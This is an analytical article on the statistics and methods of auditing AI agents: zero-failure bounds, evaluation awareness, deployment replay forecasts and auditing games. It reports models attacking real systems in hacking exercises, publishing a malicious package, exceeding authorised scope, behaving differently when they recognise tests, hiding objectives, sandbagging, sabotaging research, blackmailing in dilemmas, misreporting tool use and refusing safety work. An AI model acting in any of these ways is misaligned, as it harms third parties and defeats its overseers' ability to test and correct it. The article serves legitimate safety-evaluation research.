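Some failures require an agent to succeed at several steps in a row. To copy itself to an outside server, for instance, an agent might have to find a password, rent a machine, transfer its files and start the copy. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators often test each step separately, starting the agent from a state where the earlier steps are already done.

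In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such tests can show about an agent that can make many attempts. They used a record from the 2024 dangerous-capability tests by Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four steps. They asked how many attempts (each a single try at one step) a model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

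If the agent starts over after each failure, the record supports the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps the steps it has already completed, the record supports the limit for only 10 attempts.

The calculation uses the zero-failure bound. If the agent succeeds at every step with probability p, the chance of 40 failures in 40 tries is (1 − p)^40, and setting this to 2.5% gives p = 8.8%. Under full reset, the agent can finish only by succeeding four times in a row. The probability of this from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Such a run could start at any of B − 3 places in B attempts, so the total risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% until B passes 169. The researchers also proved that this limit holds for any unequal mixture of step probabilities compatible with the record.

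If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come at any point. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance of at least four successes in ten attempts is about 0.8%. With eleven attempts, the chance is about 1.2%, which is over the limit. An auditor therefore needs to find out whether the agent can save files, reuse a password it has found or leave notes for its next session, since any of these may preserve progress.

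Testing by steps is attractive because it needs few tests. Forty runs of the whole task without a success would only rule out success rates above 8.8%, whereas forty tests of separate steps seem to rule out anything above 6 in 100,000 for a single run. The lower figure comes from multiplying the results for the separate steps, which requires an assumption that the tests do not check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call it the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of succeeding at the next step in real use is never higher than its chance in the prepared test, whatever has happened so far.

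Multiplying the success rates of individual steps assumes that the steps are independent, and a hidden common cause would violate that assumption. Suppose that one user in 100 knows a prompt that makes the agent succeed at everything, and that the agent otherwise always fails. In separate tests with randomly chosen users, each step has a 1% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 1 in 10,000 for a two-step task, but the true rate is 1 in 100, because a user who knows the prompt gets the agent past both steps.

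The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its attempts or if the prepared states are harder to work from than those it reaches by itself. The calculation also assumes there is no other route to the goal. An earlier analysis by Højmark and colleagues found that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task. So 169 is best treated as the number of attempts needed under favourable assumptions. If the steps share a cause, the auditor needs tests of the whole task.

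### When tests depend on one another

The basic zero-failure bound has the same weakness, because (1 − p)^n is correct only for independent tests. Suppose an auditor builds 10,000 tasks from 100 templates, changing the names and dates to make 100 versions of each. If the agent always treats the versions of a template alike, the auditor has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%.

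Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 100 versions per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 10,000 tests are then equivalent to about 920 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.33%. At that rate, a million daily tasks would produce over 3,000 failures a day.

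An auditor cannot estimate ρ from a run with no failures, since every result is the same. The auditor can check whether an older version of the agent's failures clustered by template, or avoid the problem by drawing each task separately from real requests. Repeating the same few hundred prompts is the worst option for a claim about general use, though it is a good way to measure how reliably the agent handles those prompts.

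### What Bayesian methods add

The probability that a claim is true depends on both the test result and how plausible the claim was beforehand, and Bayesian methods combine the two. "95% confidence" is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the claim is true, but it doesn't account for how plausible the claim was before the test.

Suppose only one in ten of the agents that developers submit is good, failing once in a million tasks, and the rest are bad, failing exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000. A good agent completes 300,000 tests without a failure 74% of the time, and a bad one does so 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 agents, 74 good ones and 45 bad ones pass, so an agent that passes has a 62% chance of being good. This is the p to use in Coleman's rule, and it is well below 95%.

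The starting probability needs evidence of its own. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last four agents were all good, the next has a 5/6, or 83%, chance of being good. A clean run of 300,000 tests would then raise that probability to about 99%. Littlewood and Strigini add that the formula works only if the new product resembles the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

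A Bayesian conclusion can depend almost entirely on the starting belief. In one published example, someone who tests a program for only a thousand hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they almost fully believed this before the test. An auditor who reports a Bayesian result should therefore also show the result under a more sceptical starting belief.

Bayesian methods are also useful for repeated runs of the same prompt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate success rate for each prompt in a benchmark, with a range of uncertainty that narrows as runs are added. If all refusal rates are considered equally likely before testing, ten refusals in ten runs leave a 5% chance that the model's true refusal rate for that prompt is below 76%.

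A single run does not show how consistently a system performs. On 27 questions that required web searches, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 correctly in one run. After repeated runs, the most likely number of questions it could answer correctly more than 90% of the time was six. The second figure measures consistency, so it is more useful to a buyer who needs dependable answers. Averages can also leave out serious failures on individual prompts. GPT-4o mini refused most of 100 harmful prompts almost every time, yet there was a 90% probability that its refusal rate on at least one of them was below 2%.

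Because the estimates update after every run, the evaluator can use the next run on the prompt whose result is most uncertain. Choosing runs this way cut their number by more than 40% in two tests of agents. For the harmful prompts, it saved almost no runs when the threshold was as high as 95% refusals, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike and each needed many runs to show that it cleared the threshold. This problem is common with safety claims, since there are often few failures to guide the choice of the next prompt. The estimates also treat the prompts as independent and cover only those in the benchmark, so an auditor who wants a rate for general use still has to sample new tasks.

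## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

Running 300,000 tests without a failure puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate only for tasks like those tested, and only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Suppose that 1% of customers' tasks are of a kind the tests didn't cover, and that the agent wrongly deletes a file in one of every 100 of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit in the file-deletion claim. More tests of the other 99% would not reveal this.

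When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it rated the model's misaligned behaviour as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) compares the two models again, on a simulated hacking exercise that no model could solve without going outside its assignment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

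### How use departs from the tests

What people ask of a system changes over time. OpenAI graded about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to test whether it could forecast misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during those months, so changes in use may explain only part of the variation.

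Users also change their requests as they learn what a system can do. If the file agent is good at tidying folders, customers will give it larger and messier ones, and tests based on last year's requests won't include them.

Many tests are much shorter than real tasks. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked outside systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work came in between. A test that gives an instruction and grades the next action would make this model seem far more likely to follow instructions than it is in a long task.

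Real tools also fail in ways that test tools may not. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command to end it was broken. The model tried to give up seven more times, and meanwhile broke into an outside party's machine. If the command had worked, the test would have recorded that the model sensibly gave up.

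### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can undermine even a test that covers the right tasks. If a model recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of the 300,000 tests are informative, and the zero-failure bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. How close a real model comes to this worst case depends on how often it recognises tests and whether it then acts differently.

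The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models whether an interaction was a test or real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't reveal whether the model had recognised the test while doing the task. Researchers can instead count how often a model mentions testing, unprompted, in its answers or written reasoning.

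*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which four models worked as research assistants at an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5 did not suspect a test.

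A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed, even when its reasoning is visible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six openly available models. In each, a pattern of activations separated test questions from ordinary conversations, with a best AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that the model recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. The signal may partly reflect the style of the questions, so the study doesn't establish that the models knew they were being tested and didn't say so.

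Williams and colleagues measured how much tests stand out from ordinary use. They collected GPT-5.2's work from real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and standard tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each item came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about how people would grade or oversee its work. The table includes tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer would not accept) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

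| Source of GPT-5.2's work | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Tests of mathematics, coding and other capabilities were about as easy to recognise, at 98.9% or more. Most of the false alarms in real use came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

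Models' awareness of being tested has already prevented at least one outside assessment. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model often said it was being tested, which made the results unreliable. The evaluator appears to have been Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness was "so strong". By April 2026, Anthropic was devoting part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview to test awareness that the model does not express.

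### What happens when researchers change the belief

If a model recognises a test but would have acted the same way without recognising it, the result is still valid. To check this, researchers change what the model seems to believe about whether it is being tested and compare its behaviour. Some add or remove a thought about testing in the model's written reasoning. Others use steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations as it works.

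*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites two studies from 2025. Schoen and colleagues found that editing models' thoughts about being tested changed how often they took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, in different models. In another experiment, summarised by Longterm Wiki, steering reduced a model's mentions of testing from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while its misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original score of zero was therefore too low, although the model still behaved well in more than 90% of cases.

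The effect also varies by behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing awareness and related patterns made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. An auditor therefore can't use one correction factor for every claim about a model.

Awareness of being tested also takes different forms, which can affect behaviour differently. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied how an open model, Qwen3-32B, responded to a safety benchmark. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. They then inserted 11 such thoughts about testing into reasoning that had shown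 no awareness, and 10 of them changed compliance in the expected direction. Steering might therefore greatly reduce mentions of testing without reducing the kind that affects safety.

These interventions are crude. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model return empty answers, and milder steering may impair its judgement in ways unrelated to testing. The edits to written reasoning avoid that problem and still change behaviour, which supports Schoen and Nitishinskaya's view that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The size of the effect is still uncertain, so an auditor needs to measure it on the model under test.

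### Real systems mistaken for a test

Models can also mistake real work for a test. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in hacking exercises built by one partner company, in which a model has to break into a practice target and find hidden text. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the real internet. In seven runs, they attacked real organisations' systems.

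Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each result from the run, in isolation, to other copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its actions.

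Anthropic does much of its training in simulations and thinks this may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But the false belief doesn't fully explain the attack. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. It abandoned its original route only when it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

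In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was authorised. Signs that the company was real did not deter it, but a notice forbidding access reduced its rate of action against the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. In September, the company said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. Similar behaviour has also occurred without the configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised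 actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

The incidents make test results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, always after stating, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. The figure may therefore overstate how often the model would harm real systems, especially since the automated tester was trying to provoke it. But when Mythos 5 attacked real systems, it had also said that it was in a simulation, so the auditor can't dismiss the result.

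A file agent could cause the same two errors. If it deletes freely in folders it believes are for practice, it may fail tests and still be careful with customers' work. But if it mistakes a customer's folder named "test" for a practice folder, the customer loses real files.

Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it had become more uncertain. An auditor can address the uncertainty more directly by running the same task with and without a statement that the task is an exercise, and reporting how often the behaviour occurs in each case.

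### When the developer trains on similar cases

A developer that finds a failure will want to train the model to avoid it, and examples that resemble the test are the easiest to produce. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether training on such examples works. The test used fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of runs on average.

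The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations. The developer would have had a much better test score but a model that was little safer in general, and the test could no longer have detected the problem.

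Other training generalised much better. In one set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these examples improved the test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and it produced the model with the best overall score on the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

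It's hard to predict which training will generalise. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on documents they had seen earlier in training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of good behaviour are often not enough, and that teaching a model the principles behind the behaviour can be more effective. But most of their results come from experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

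An auditor should ask how closely a model's training resembled the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Zero observed failures in a test is good evidence about Astra's general behaviour only if Astra had not trained on similar cases and did not recognise the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

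### Forecasts built from real use

In a study of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI tested one remedy for several of these problems. It took recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. It graded the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and searched them for unfamiliar ones. It used the rate of each kind in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model was released, OpenAI graded real conversations the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

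For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about the use of tools. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15 per 100,000.

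The replays were also better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

The assumption that rates would not change was harder to beat. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. They did better on large changes, which matter most, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 comparisons in which the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

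The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. However, a retrospective audit of the replays for GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, found the behaviour even though no one had written a test for it.

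If the forecast could be 1.5 times too low, it would have to be below 1 in 150,000 to keep the file agent's true failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If it could be 21 times too low, it would have to be below 1 in 2.1 million. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure rates below about 1 in 200,000, so the developer would need many more replays to claim the larger safety margin.

Agents are harder to replay than chats because each action can change files or other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. It gave the imitator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge had to pick the real session from a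 pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. This is good evidence that the simulations are realistic, but OpenAI has published a comparison of forecast and later rates only for chat, not for agents.

Outside auditors rarely have recent private conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to forecast how often models misbehave in real use. The forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the rest. An auditor of the file agent would therefore need recent task records from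 the developer or its customers.

### Held-out tests and realism checks

A held-out test, which the developer never sees, guards against training on the test. The Kutasov experiments are good evidence for the value of such tests, because the separate audit revealed what the improved test score had hidden. But these tests become less useful over time. Anthropic now includes its simulated versions of the summer's incidents in its standard pre-release testing. If it also trains on similar cases, good scores on these simulations will mean less, and an outside auditor will need new tests.

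Keeping a test secret doesn't make it look like real use. GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% and 99.5% of the items from two of OpenAI's private test sets as tests, almost as high a share as for public ones.

Auditors can directly check how realistic a test is. AISI collected its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran the tasks in its test environment. Souly and colleagues then showed models one session of each kind and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. In 74% of similar comparisons on the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 judged AISI's environment less test-like than the tool that environment was built on.

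Models could still easily distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions because the scenarios were so sensitive and high-stakes. A more realistic environment cannot remove that clue. But if real users would set the same tasks, a model should be just as likely to mistake them for tests in real use, and the test may still predict its behaviour. An auditor should therefore compare real and simulated versions of the same task before concluding that a model's suspicion of being tested has made a result unreliable.

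Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research in AISI's simulations, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when AISI's researchers asked it to help with their real work. Those two refusals are only anecdotal evidence that behaviour in the tests predicts behaviour in use. AISI found no sabotage in any of the four models, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages work only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

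## What the auditor must be able to see

Suppose a developer claims that its file agent contains no hidden rule for deleting files. An agent with such a rule might delete files only in folders that mention one particular company. It would pass any tests that left out the company's name, with the same record as an agent without the rule.

Seth and Sankarapu raise a difficulty with absence claims, which are claims that a system lacks some property or never does something. If a model suppresses every sign of a property during testing, its test record gives no reason to believe the property is absent, however many tests the auditor runs.

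The argument depends on the concealment being perfect. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden rule. If the rule would never show in a test, that estimate should stay at 1% however many tests the agent passes. If the rule would show in one test out of 100, an agent that has it has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests, and passing all 300 reduces the estimate to about 1 in 2,000. An auditor can therefore make concealment improbable by varying the wording, language, tools and length of the tasks.

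However, the auditor doesn't know how good the concealment is. If one in ten hidden rules would escape every test the auditor could devise, clean tests can't lower the auditor's suspicion below about 1 in 1,000. By Coleman's rule, that is low enough unless the loss is more than about 1,000 times the gain.

Seth and Sankarapu, who accept behavioural tests for ordinary claims, consider the objection that aviation and medicine manage with tests and safety arguments. They reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions these products meet. Language models have no comparable limits. Seth and Sankarapu say they would reconsider if evaluators began routinely using behaviour alone to catch hidden objectives before release.

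A hidden aim can harm a buyer only if it affects what the model does, so the auditor needs to know whether anything in the model would make it act differently under conditions that the tests left out. Looking inside the model can help to answer this, but, like the tests, it doesn't provide proof. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to look right on a particular internal test, so they want several kinds of internal evidence to agree.

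### What each level of access allows

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The table shows what an auditor can do with each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers and actions | Estimate failure rates; change a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes |
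| Grey-box | Also token probabilities or written reasoning | Calculate the chance of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear; read the model's stated plans |
| White-box, reading only | Also activations | Train detectors for lies or other hidden states |
| White-box, with changes | Also the weights, and permission to alter them | Disable or steer parts of the model; retrain it to bring out abilities it hides |
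| Material outside the model | Training data, system prompts, logs, code | Look for what the developer taught the model; build realistic tests |

These boundaries vary. Seth and Sankarapu, for example, count reading activations as grey-box access if the auditor doesn't hold the weights. A contract should therefore list what the auditor will receive, not just name a level.

A linear probe is the simplest detector that reads a model's internal activity. The auditor collects activations from examples with known labels, such as lies and honest answers, and finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two groups. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in 1,000 were a lie, fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be lies.

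A probe can detect something that accompanies lying but doesn't help cause it. Activation patching tests for causes. The auditor replaces the activations in one part of the model with those from a different prompt and checks how the output changes. If the model stops refusing a dangerous request, that part contributes to the refusal.

Material from outside the model can matter as much to an auditor as the model's internals. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its tests from. The average score on their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the auditor did not need access to the weights to achieve this. The rate at which the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

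### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers can measure the value of access with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model an objective connected with reward hacking and trained it to keep that objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model.

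*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the team that failed could only query the model, whereas a team with the weights and training data succeeded.

This is some evidence that deeper access helps, but with one model and four teams, skill and luck could explain part of the difference. The result also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a follow-up in which AI agents playing the same game needed both tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and a way to search its training data by meaning.

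Internal evidence can help an auditor decide what to test. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it through ordinary conversation with the model.

A single agent won the game in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on unfamiliar models.

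### Detection rates across many models

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess.

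The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual conversation format, where the target might reveal what it hid as an assistant.

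Another black-box tool made the target write the user's next message instead of its own. This was particularly useful for models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the models treated such users. In the versions with the weaker training against confession, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped it find this behaviour. A hidden rule about one company, like the file agent's, can therefore sometimes show in outputs if the auditor can control exactly what text enters the model, which ordinary customers often can't do.

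White-box tools helped only with the easiest targets. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with white-box tools. Among models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. One tool steered models towards honesty, but they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

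These results challenge the case for white-box access less than they seem to. The agent had no access to training data, which had been important in the earlier game, and it made poor use of good evidence. In one case, a tool showed internal activity related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have noticed the connection.

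How well a model hides its flaw greatly affects whether an audit will find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher who reviewed the results correctly classified all five models within two hours, using only their behaviour.

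The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were hard to notice among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the examples by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An auditor who receives only a developer's averages could easily miss such saboteurs.

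The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game than Treutlein and colleagues, who had not trained the saboteurs to hide. In the Institute's game, some of the models concealed their abilities, and the team that made them was trying to fool the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that the auditors classified one of five models correctly using prompts and internal detectors, and two of five when they could also train the models. Tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result shows that white-box access doesn't guarantee success.

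### When queries are enough

In a medical experiment, an auditor that could only query the models did very well. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial to predict death or disability after a stroke. They then made 24 faulty copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could see only its predictions.

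Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96% (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). All three misses were on one model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect. For two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights, but this barely improved its description of what the networks computed.

A stroke model of this kind takes 25 inputs and returns one number. It cannot recognise an audit, so an auditor can explore it thoroughly without worrying about concealment. The flaws were also large, and Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple program written to find those kinds of flaw found all 24. The experiment is good evidence that black-box access can be enough to audit small prediction models, but it provides little evidence about language models that may behave differently under test.

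Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model at all.

### False alarms

An auditor who expects to find a hidden objective may report one in a harmless model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor that read a model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. When an ordinary Llama model was instructed not to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly cleared it only 8% of the time. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor cleared it about half the time. When the auditor was wrong, it usually reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged.

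Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden objective, and that an audit flags 58% of these but also flags half of the harmless models. The probability of a hidden objective is then 5.8% for a flagged model and 4.2% for an unflagged one, so the buyer learns almost nothing from either result. If someone could investigate every flagged model and dismiss all the false alarms, a clean result would reduce the probability to 2.2%. Anyone who cites a detection rate should therefore give the false alarm rate too.

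### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

These detection rates come from models that researchers deliberately gave flaws, and the method they used affects the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models with planted decision rules and found that the original training had made them worse at conversation and changed how they reasoned. They then planted the same rules with a method that did less damage.

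The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers, became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Tests on damaged models may therefore understate what such a tool can do. Sheshadri and colleagues have the opposite concern, that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces and makes planted flaws too easy to find. Nobody knows which effect is larger in a commercial model, so a detection rate of 58% on planted flaws could be too high or too low for real ones.

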